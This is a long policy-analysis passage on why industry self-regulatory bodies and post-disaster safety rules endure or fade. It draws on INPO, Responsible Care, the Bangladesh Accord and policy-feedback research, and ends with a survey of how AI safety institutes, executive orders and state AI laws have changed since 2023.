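To make the other companies follow its rules, the body needs a penalty that costs each of them more than 8 million dollars a year. Expulsion is enough only if membership is worth that much to the company, and often it isn't. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced the damage that accidents at member companies did to the rest of the industry, but non-members benefited as much as members. Trade associations also have trouble imposing other penalties, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

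An industry body that cannot punish its members may attract the wrong ones. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two dangers besides free riding: adverse selection, in which companies with poor records join to look respectable, and moral hazard, in which members stop trying because nobody can see what they do.

The companies' shared interest in safety also shrinks as public alarm fades. If alarm fell so far that an accident would cost each company only $400 million, one company's equipment would be worth $8 million a year to the entire industry, less than the equipment costs. The companies would then have no financial reason to demand it of each other.

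Three bodies that industries set up after disasters have handled these problems very differently.

| | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Responsible Care | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1979, after Three Mile Island | 1989, after Bhopal | 2013, after Rana Plaza |
| Who must join | Nobody by law, but every American nuclear utility belongs | Every member of the main chemical trade association | Nobody, but a brand that signs is bound for the full term |
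| Who inspects | The institute's staff and engineers from other operators | At first the members themselves; outside auditors since 2005 | Independent engineers; since 2020 a council of factory owners, brands and unions |
| What a failing member suffers | Pressure from its peers, then suspension, which would limit its insurance | Possible expulsion, which the association did not use in the first decade | A factory loses its orders from every signatory; a brand faces arbitration |
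| Who else relies on the findings | The utilities' insurer and, in part, the federal regulator | Few outsiders | Unions, workers and other buyers, who can read the published reports |

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of Three Mile Island. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor had belonged to it continuously since then.

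INPO sends teams to each plant to compare it with standards that are often stricter than the law requires. The teams include engineers on loan from other utilities, more than 600 of them in 2006, who know how a good plant is run and where the staff of a bad one might hide problems. INPO then gives the utility a written report and a single numerical rating. It keeps the reports from the public, but at private meetings it has shown chief executives how their plants rate against everyone else's. A chief executive who might not read a technical report will probably notice a low ranking that the rest of the industry has seen.

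If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's president raises it with the chief executive and then, if necessary, with the utility's board. The last step is suspension, which INPO had never used by 2007. A penalty may go unused because the threat works or because nobody takes it seriously, but there is some evidence that INPO's threat works. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the plant's owner blaming its senior management, and within months its two most senior executives had left or announced that they would.

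Suspension would also make it harder for a utility to get insurance, which federal rules require reactor owners to carry. Many utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reads INPO's reports. Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's losses, so they have a direct reason to want careless members caught.

INPO can also turn to the regulator. By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. A former NRC official told Camacho for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that the commission has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

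Good operation also saves money, so a utility has less to gain from cheating. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO also benefited from starting with a small group of utilities that mostly did not compete for customers and could share information easily. But it kept its members after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, so a lack of competition can't fully explain its survival.

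Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which credits INPO with a large part in transforming nuclear safety. INPO's own figures fit his account. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. But the NRC had also tightened its rules after the accident, and because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. Neither organisation caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid by 2002.

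INPO now has difficulty getting new reactor companies to join. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs was in INPO's programme for suppliers. Several others said they might join later. A start-up without an operating plant has less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility with six reactors, and may see INPO mainly as a source of paperwork. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Insurers may persuade others to join, since they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

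### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency response. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive.

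An Australian study (Cunningham 1994, in *Policing Pollution*) had already identified free riding and related problems as weaknesses of the programme. King and Lenox looked for the effect in emissions data. They followed 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their data were the quantities of toxic chemicals that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

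Companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. Members' emissions then improved no faster than those of other companies. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

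Companies chose whether to join, which can bias any such comparison. If the ones with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without directly changing what its Louisiana plant emits. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of cuts. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread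 to the company's other plants, which may not always be true.

The same two economists found much better results on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, or about 15 per cent from the same starting point. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. Members may have policed accidents and neglected pollution because an explosion makes the news and hurts every company's reputation, while a little extra pollution from one plant usually does not.

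The association later tightened the programme by requiring outside auditors to certify every member. It announced the requirement in 2002, started the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The published version of that paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 plants and found no detectable effect on accidents.

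This may be because the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress. They don't require any particular level of emissions, so a company with high emissions can still pass an independent audit.

Responsible Care has formally survived for 37 years, but the evidence that it has reduced pollution is poor. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities are under outside audit. It also reports that members' sulphur emissions have fallen by 45 per cent since 2017 and their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent, but it does not compare members with other companies. Like many treaties, the programme may have lasted partly because it has asked so little of its members.

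### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors for Western brands had visited factories in the building without identifying the structural danger. Unions had proposed a binding safety agreement before the collapse, but only two companies had signed it, too few for it to take effect. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands signed a successor agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

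The Accord only partly fits the definition of a self-regulatory body. Brands paid for it but governed it jointly with unions, and its inspectors checked the brands' suppliers. It was a five-year contract that more than 200 brands eventually signed. Independent engineers inspected each factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published their findings. The factory had to make repairs by set dates, and the brands had to ensure that it could afford them. If a factory refused, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

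The unions could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration, then ask a court in the brand's own country to enforce the result. A company can't revise such a contract on its own, as it can most voluntary commitments, including those of AI developers. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million.

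By 2021 the Accord's engineers had carried out about 38,000 inspections at some 1,600 factories, which employed around two million people. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed more than 120,000 hazards, and nearly 200 factories had lost their contracts over safety. The repairs took much longer than planned. When the first contract ended in 2018, factories had corrected about 85 per cent of the problems from the first inspections, but fewer than 200 had corrected all of them. It is harder to say how many deaths the repairs prevented.

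Most of the brands signed a second contract in 2018, but factory owners and the government wanted the foreign inspectors out, and a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord's Dhaka office to close. After a long dispute, the Accord handed its inspections in June 2020 to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners, brands and unions have equal representation. The inspections continued, but factory owners now shared control over the inspectors. Brands and unions signed the International Accord in 2021, which kept binding arbitration, and they later extended the scheme to Pakistan. In November 2023 they renewed it for three years, with an automatic renewal for three more.

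North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign the first Accord, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Instead, they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories and published its findings, but unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration. It closed when its five-year term expired at the end of 2018. Some of its members then backed a smaller monitoring organisation, Nirapon, which moved its operations out of Bangladesh in 2020 after court proceedings of its own.

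The Alliance seems to have done as well as the Accord while it operated. By its own count, its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the time it closed, and more than 400 had finished all of them. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, so both schemes counted some of the same repairs. The Accord's binding contract therefore probably mattered less for repairs in the first five years than for what happened afterwards. The unions had rights under the Accord that they would lose if it ended, and they pressed the brands to renew it. The Alliance had no equivalent group. But European brands also faced more pressure from unions and customers at home, which may explain why they accepted a binding contract and later renewed it.

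### Features of the bodies that worked

Under both INPO and the Accord, outsiders can penalize a company that fails to meet safety standards. In INPO's case, an insurer can refuse to cover a plant and a regulator can shut it down. Under the Accord, unions can take a brand to arbitration, and if one signatory brand stops buying from a factory over safety, all the others do too. Responsible Care instead relied on companies being willing to embarrass each other.

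Andrew King reaches a similar conclusion in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He finds that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and have a clear and impartial way to judge compliance. He says they also need a forum for changing the rules, which should help them avoid drift too.

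The share of the industry that a body covers also matters. INPO includes every nuclear utility, so no established competitor saves money by staying out. By 1996, Responsible Care covered about 160 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's data, though those members owned about a third of the plants.

Keeping inspection separate from lobbying probably also helps. INPO does not promote nuclear power to the public or to legislators, because doing so would damage its credibility. In 2010 its leaders explained their system to the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The commission later recommended a similar body for offshore drilling and warned that the American Petroleum Institute was unsuitable for the job because it was a lobbyist. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety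 inside the institute.

These conclusions rest on very few cases. Researchers know about INPO and Responsible Care partly because both have lasted, which is the same selection bias that misled Kaufman about government agencies. No one seems to have tracked, from their founding, all the self-regulatory bodies that industries set up after disasters, so their hazard rate is unknown. INPO also has nearly every helpful feature, including a small membership and a product that sells better when plants run safely. An industry that copied INPO's inspections but lacked a similar insurer and regulator might end up with something closer to Responsible Care.

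### Whether self-regulation delays the law

Critics argue that industries set up these bodies to avoid stricter laws. Michael Givel used confidential documents from the chemical association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort with this purpose, according to an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution study. If legislators hold off because of a weak programme until public attention has faded, they may lose their best chance to pass a law.

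If Responsible Care was meant to prevent regulation, it did not do so for long. In 1990, a year after the programme began, Congress ordered new federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. Vidovic and her colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. Without the programme, stricter laws might have come sooner, but they might also have borrowed less from practices that companies had already tried.

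A self-regulatory body can also keep regulating when the government withdraws. Responsible Care's auditors check security, among other things, so member plants still had some obligations when the federal chemical-plant rules expired in 2023. But the programme did not cover many of the plants that had been under those rules, and it could not check workers against the terrorist watchlist.

The nuclear industry now offers a larger test. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted changes that, together with other recent and proposed cuts, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, who once worked at INPO on loan from a utility, has defended fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's checks are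 far more intrusive than the NRC's. Since INPO will keep inspecting, the cuts should do less harm than in an industry without such a body.

However, INPO depends on the NRC, which is cutting back. Utilities have less reason to fear INPO's warnings if the NRC is less likely to act on them. INPO's inspection reports, unlike the NRC's, are also not public. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that when the White House commission considered a similar body for oil drilling, its co-chairman William Reilly insisted that the body should supplement strong federal regulation.

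A drafter could write that condition into law by letting the regulator reduce its own inspections only while every operator belongs to the industry body and the regulator can read the body's reports in full. If an operator left or the body withheld a report, government inspections would automatically return to their earlier level. The legislature would also have to keep paying for enough inspectors to make that possible, since a regulator that has lost its experienced staff can't replace them in a few months.

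## Building support that outlasts public attention

A legislature keeps funding inspections only if someone presses it to. The public does this for a while after a disaster, but later the pressure has to come from the rule's constituency, the people and firms that benefit from the rule and will defend it. If a rule with a strong constituency would survive in almost any legal form, a drafter should worry less about fixed terms and trust funds and more about who will still want the rule in ten years.

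Opinion polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether support for it will last. Eric Patashnik told the political scientist Matt Grossmann in an interview that organised interest groups tend to matter more in the long run, because they understand a policy's details and notice who pays. He also said that a new programme may need at least a decade to take root. Berry, Burden and Howell found that federal programmes faced a risk of outright termination of about 1 per cent a year for the first ten years, after which the risk slowly declined.

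### Airline deregulation and the 1986 tax reform

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* deals with reforms that spread a small benefit across the public and take something away from an organised group, as safety rules usually do. He argues that such a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that sustained the old policy, as airline deregulation did and the 1986 tax reform did not.

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended those controls and also set an end date for the board, the institution most likely to undo the reform. The board closed on 31 December 1984, as Smith and Cox note in *Airline Deregulation*. After that, an airline that wanted its protection back would have had to persuade Congress to create a new agency.

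Deregulation also changed the airline industry. In Kelman's summary of the book, it bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from regulation, brought in new airlines and stimulated investment in new route systems. American Airlines had opposed deregulation but later built much of its business around a hub at Dallas, where passengers changed planes. It would have lost much of that investment if officials had started assigning routes again.

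The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks that benefited a small number of taxpayers to pay for lower rates for most others. But it left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, and it came with no new limits on lobbying or campaign money. A company that lost a tax break in 1986 could ask the same committees for another the next year. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, according to Kamarck, and many of them weakened or reversed parts of the reform. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the reform passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks as president, so a change of party does not explain this.

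Nobody had much reason to stop him, because most taxpayers couldn't tell how much any one loophole cost them and no large industry had reorganised itself around a simpler tax code. Mehrotra and Bayer also describe the reform as unravelling, but they caution that later Congresses did not completely overturn it.

### How a rule gains defenders

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for how a policy changes the politics around it. When the United States deregulated its airlines, closing the aeronautics board left supporters of the old system with nowhere to lobby. Investment in hubs made deregulation expensive to reverse. The new airlines owed their existence to the reform, so its supporters could rely on them to defend it.

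The 1990s reform of federal purchasing that Patashnik studied achieved only some of this. As Kelman describes it, the reform closed one forum where losing bidders could challenge computer contracts, and it attracted technology firms that had not traditionally supplied the government. But the lawyers who handled such challenges stayed in business, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing a scandal than from encouraging good purchasing. The simpler procedures mostly survived, but the attempt to make officials bolder did not.

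Another success in Patashnik's book is the acid rain programme of 1990, which let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. By 2012, however, the permits were worth almost nothing, because court rulings and newer regulations had forced deeper cuts in emissions by other means. The air stayed cleaner, but the trading system was hardly used.

Airline deregulation is also hard to copy for safety rules. It removed a regulator, and competition then largely sustained the change without annual funding. A safety rule needs inspectors every year, and a legislature can't reasonably plan to bankrupt the companies it regulates. The nearest equivalent is to move safety regulation out of an agency that promotes the industry, as Japan did after Fukushima, and to give at least some companies a reason to prefer the new arrangement.

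### Rules that organise their opponents

A rule can also create new opponents. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, go too far or threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to. In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) says it charts how much more frequent these backlashes have become.

The quick repeal of the 1988 Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which Congress had passed overwhelmingly, is an extreme example. The IBM Center for The Business of Government reports that older people had to start paying premiums immediately for benefits that would come later. The richest owed up to $800 extra a year, but opponents falsely claimed that everyone would owe that much. Patashnik and Zelizer report that support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain most.

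Safety rules can also be undone soon after they take effect. American regulators required most new cars of the 1974 model year to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. It annoyed drivers every day, often because it malfunctioned or registered a bag of shopping as a passenger. Little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred the regulator from requiring such a device.

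A law can survive a backlash and still lose the parts its designers valued most. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, brought visible costs early, while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. Patashnik told Grossmann that the protection for people with existing illnesses was popular and lasted. But Congress repealed a tax on expensive health plans and abolished a board meant to restrain spending, both of which economists had considered important for controlling costs. A safety law could similarly keep its hotline and annual report but lose the power to shut a plant.

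Patashnik also warns, in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, that scholars developed the theory of policy feedback when the parties were less polarised and competed less fiercely. Lasting support may therefore be harder to build now than it was for programmes such as Social Security. A law that one party opposed already has organised opponents. Ragusa and Birkhead found that a law was more likely to be repealed if one party had supplied the votes than if the same number had come from both. After a disaster, drafters should therefore be willing to give up some provisions to get votes from both parties.

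### What a drafter can build in

A programme gains supporters faster if people see its benefits early. The Social Security Act of 1935 began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942. Meanwhile, a rival scheme that gave immediate aid to poor old people was becoming more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous. Early benefits are harder to show with safety rules, because people don't see the accidents the rules prevent. A drafter can at least schedule the most visible work first, such as new alarms, exits or medical checks for people who live near a plant.

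Benefits can also be too small to win support. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to concentrate money on a dozen struggling cities. To gain votes, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding. No city received enough money to make the programme worth fighting for, and within a few years the government had folded it into another.

The timing of a rule's costs also affects whether companies support it. Suppose that a rule costs each plant $150 million over ten years. Under one version, a plant spends $100 million on equipment at the start and $5 million a year to run it. Under the other, a plant spends $15 million a year on guards and paperwork. After the first year, repeal would save the first plant $45 million over the remaining nine years and the second plant $135 million. The first plant's $100 million is a sunk cost, so repeal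 wouldn't recover it. Repeal would also let a new competitor avoid the whole $150 million, so the first plant's owner may well prefer to keep the rule.

Companies that have already spent money complying with a rule may help defend it, as American power companies did with limits on mercury from coal-fired power stations. By 2018, when the first Trump administration was reconsidering the legal basis for the limits, the companies had spent about $18 billion on compliance. Their main associations asked the administration to leave the limits alone. The companies also wanted to keep recovering the money from customers, which would have been harder to justify without a rule. In 2020 the administration withdrew the legal finding behind the limits but kept the limits themselves. However, sunk costs do less to protect yearly maintenance and inspection, and companies that have paid for equipment to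 meet one standard may resist a better one later.

Large companies sometimes ask for regulation because they want their rivals to face the same costs. In 2007, after Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many for lead paint, the American toy industry asked the government to make safety testing compulsory. Congress did so the next year. Mattel later won permission to test toys in its own laboratories, while small workshops struggled to pay outside laboratories. In 2011 Congress gave small makers some relief. A rule that relies on big companies for support needs an affordable way for small ones to comply, or it will turn them into opponents who are easy to sympathise with.

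Survivors and bereaved families can keep up pressure for much longer than the general public. After a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 and killed 50 people, the victims' families helped persuade Congress to require most airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. The families were still defending the requirement when Congress left it in place in 2024, though pilots' unions defended it too, so its survival wasn't due to the families alone. Determined supporters can preserve a rule without showing that it works, and it is debatable whether this one suited the accident, since both pilots had more than 1,500 hours.

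The families had to organise and travel to Washington at their own expense. A statute can make this easier by giving such groups a formal role. Britain's Building Safety Act of 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, requires the regulator to set up a panel of residents and consult it on certain guidance. The panel represents people who live in tall buildings now, so new members can join as the survivors of one fire grow old or move on. A right to be consulted is weaker than the right to arbitration that unions had in Bangladesh.

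Publishing data can give a rule defenders who had no connection with the original disaster. In 1986, after the Bhopal gas leak and a smaller one in West Virginia, Congress required American plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. Journalists, researchers, state officials and local campaigners came to use it. When the EPA let more plants leave out detailed figures in 2006, a dozen states sued, and Congress restored the old requirements in 2009.

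A law's stated purpose may also affect how long it lasts. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that laws passed in a crisis are easier to call obsolete later. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave work to unemployed young men from 1933. Many people saw it as a temporary response to the Depression, and it had little political support left once World War II created jobs. Legislators should therefore justify a safety law by the continuing hazard and not just by the accident that prompted it.

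### Spreading a rule over several authorities

Even a strong constituency needs someone else to turn to if the main regulator stops enforcing the rule. *Regulatory Horcruxes* (Light 2018) examines the strategy of placing parts of a programme with other federal agencies, the states or private parties, so that the programme continues if a new government weakens the central agency. Each part placed elsewhere is a "regulatory horcrux", named after the objects in which the villain of the Harry Potter novels hides pieces of his soul so that killing his body will not kill him.

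Light expects a trade-off between how well each arrangement resists a hostile federal government and how much it can achieve:

| Who shares the programme | Example | Resistance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another federal agency | The EPA and the Department of Energy share a label for efficient appliances | Lowest | Highest |
| States | A state can refuse approval for a project that needs a federal permit to discharge into its waters | Middle | Middle |
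| Private parties | Citizens can sue companies that break federal pollution law | Highest | Lowest |

The environmental laws of the 1970s gave citizens the right to sue polluters, but such lawsuits became common only in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was cutting back enforcement. The suits are an imperfect substitute for a regulator, because the people suing must show that the pollution harms them, and any penalties go to the Treasury.

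Dividing a programme makes opponents lobby in several places and can also attract different supporters. Citing national security, Congress told the Defense Department to get a quarter of the energy for its bases from renewable sources by 2025. In 2017, while the administration was attacking the EPA's climate rules, Congress passed a defence law that called climate change a direct threat to national security.

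Spreading a rule across several authorities protects it best when they are unlikely to drop it together. If three authorities each had a 30 per cent chance of dropping a rule within ten years, and they decided independently, the chance of losing all three would be under 3 per cent. Two agencies that answer to the same president are far from independent, so adding a second one helps less than adding a state governed by the other party.

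Congress can also take back authority it has given to states. The Clean Air Act lets California set its own vehicle emission standards if the EPA grants a waiver, and lets other states copy them. When Light wrote, California's waiver was intact. The first Trump administration withdrew California's authority over greenhouse gases in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling three newer waivers. California and other states sued. Spreading a rule across states may stop one agency head from ending it, but may not stop a united federal government.

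Companies may have to report the same facts to several offices and follow conflicting standards. Each regulator may assume that another has checked a site, and after an accident it can be hard to establish who was responsible. Light cites the 9/11 Commission, which found that divisions among American intelligence agencies had kept the government from acting on what it knew. State regulators also have little control over pollution that drifts in from elsewhere.

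Light's main worry is that voters may elect a government that promises to change a rule, then find that it can't because officials and private groups they did not choose control parts of the rule. She contrasts this with the legal scholar Richard Lazarus's argument that protecting climate law from sudden reversal serves democracy by preserving the choices of future generations. His argument is strongest for irreversible harm. It does not justify scattering authority over ordinary rules that may prove mistaken. For those, it would be better to name one lead regulator and give the others limited backup powers.

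States can be useful even when nobody planned a role for them. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, find that drift can lead people to form new groups and demand new policies. In American labour law, where Congress has repeatedly failed to pass major revisions, workers formed new kinds of organisation, and many campaigns pressed states and cities for better wages. But federal law prevented states from rewriting the rules on unions. If Congress wants states to take over when a federal safety rule drifts, it has to leave them the legal authority to do so.

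### Whether design matters apart from politics

Light says researchers still need to test whether divided programmes last longer. The same gap affects most claims about design. Lewis controlled for political conditions when each agency began, but he could not measure the agency's support. Measuring it later would not solve the problem. If a good design works by creating supporters, then support ten years on is partly a result of the design, and adjusting for it would hide the design's effect. A fair comparison would need rules that had equal backing before they passed and differed only in form.

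Nobody has that comparison for most features, but other kinds of evidence would suggest that design has an effect of its own:

- A popular rule ends because of its form. The chemical-plant security rules lapsed on their end date although the industry tried to save them.
- An unpopular rule survives because of its form. The Superfund oil tax has outlasted the oil spill tax, though the revenue it raises may also have protected it.
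- A programme does better after a redesign while the same people hold power. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency both before and after they brought Social Security pensions forward, and the programme grew stronger. This is only one case, however, and Congress had to improve the programme again in 1950.
- Defenders organise after a policy begins. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that Social Security helped to make older Americans the most politically active age group.

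Campbell herself has pointed out that researchers tend to study policies that created supporters, which makes the effect look more common than it is. Freitas-Groff, whose study of close referendums avoided that problem, attributed the survival of policies more to fading interest than to new supporters.

These findings may be compatible. A permanent law can remain on the books through inertia, even with few defenders, but enforcing it takes funding that someone has to approve every year. Legal form may therefore matter most for keeping a law on the books, and a constituency for keeping it enforced. No study has tested this directly, and Freitas-Groff did not measure enforcement.

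The evidence that a rule's design matters, apart from the support behind it, is strongest for end dates, because they change what happens when nobody acts. For party caps, fixed terms and most other protections, it is not yet possible to tell how much of the apparent benefit comes from the support that produced them. Researchers could test this better in American states, which often adopt similar laws with small differences. They could follow rules that several states adopted after the same accident, some with an end date and some without, and compare how long the rules stayed in force and how many inspectors they still had. Until someone does this, a drafter who can win only a few concessions should probably start by removing the end date, then use any remaining bargaining power to give some organised group a reason to defend the rule's budget.

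## How rules for advanced AI have held up so far

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl, but governments and companies have been making safety rules for advanced AI since 2023. Several of these rules have already ended or changed.

| Rule or body | What changed | Who changed it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | New name and narrower remit, February 2025 | Technology ministry | Change of mission |
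| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | New name and remit, June 2025 | Commerce Department | Change of mission |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Revoked, January 2025 | The next president | Repeal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (2024) | Put off by 12 to 16 months, July 2026 | European Parliament and member states | Delay before the start |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Many leading models fall below its threshold | Nobody | Drift |
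| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Weaker terms before it took effect | Governor and legislature | Amendment |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Dropped, February 2026 | The company | Repeal |

### Two institutes without statutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes were meant to test the most capable models, and developers gave them access voluntarily. Neither had a statute of its own. The British institute is part of the technology ministry, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency.

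A minister could therefore change what either institute did without asking the legislature. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included looking for threats in foreign models and resisting foreign rules that would burden American companies.

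Both bodies kept testing models, so the changes did not hollow them out. The British institute was still publishing research on monitoring frontier models in December 2026. The new remits still cover AI help with biological weapons, but the changes removed a good deal of protection against discrimination. The word "security" has also spread to Germany, which has set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation.

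The lack of a statute is a weakness in the long run. Lewis's formula gives a median life of about ten years for an American agency with a single head, no statute and no other protection. The American institute survived the repeal of Biden's order on AI, probably because the order had given work to its parent agency but had not created the institute itself.

### From one executive order to another

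President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump needed only his own signature to revoke it.

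Trump had promised to keep government out of the AI industry's way. But in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to be covered. The framework would give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before release.

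The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing. The law and policy site Just Security argued that it could not have done so anyway, because it invoked no statute and courts would have stopped it. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from the public until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the episode chaotic.

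Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said this kind of access should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the government reportedly cleared a general release.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will not treat a request as optional. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open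 Questions*.

Biden's order made demands of companies but gave the president little. The present arrangement gives the executive control over valuable products, which makes it more like Section 702 than the chemical-plant rules, and later presidents may well want to keep it. But the secrecy makes it almost impossible to judge how durable the arrangement is. Officials could stop checking models, or check one company's and not another's, and outsiders would have no published standard to judge them against.

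### California and New York

In the United States, only states have passed statutes aimed at the most advanced AI models. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, leaves out all of these requirements.

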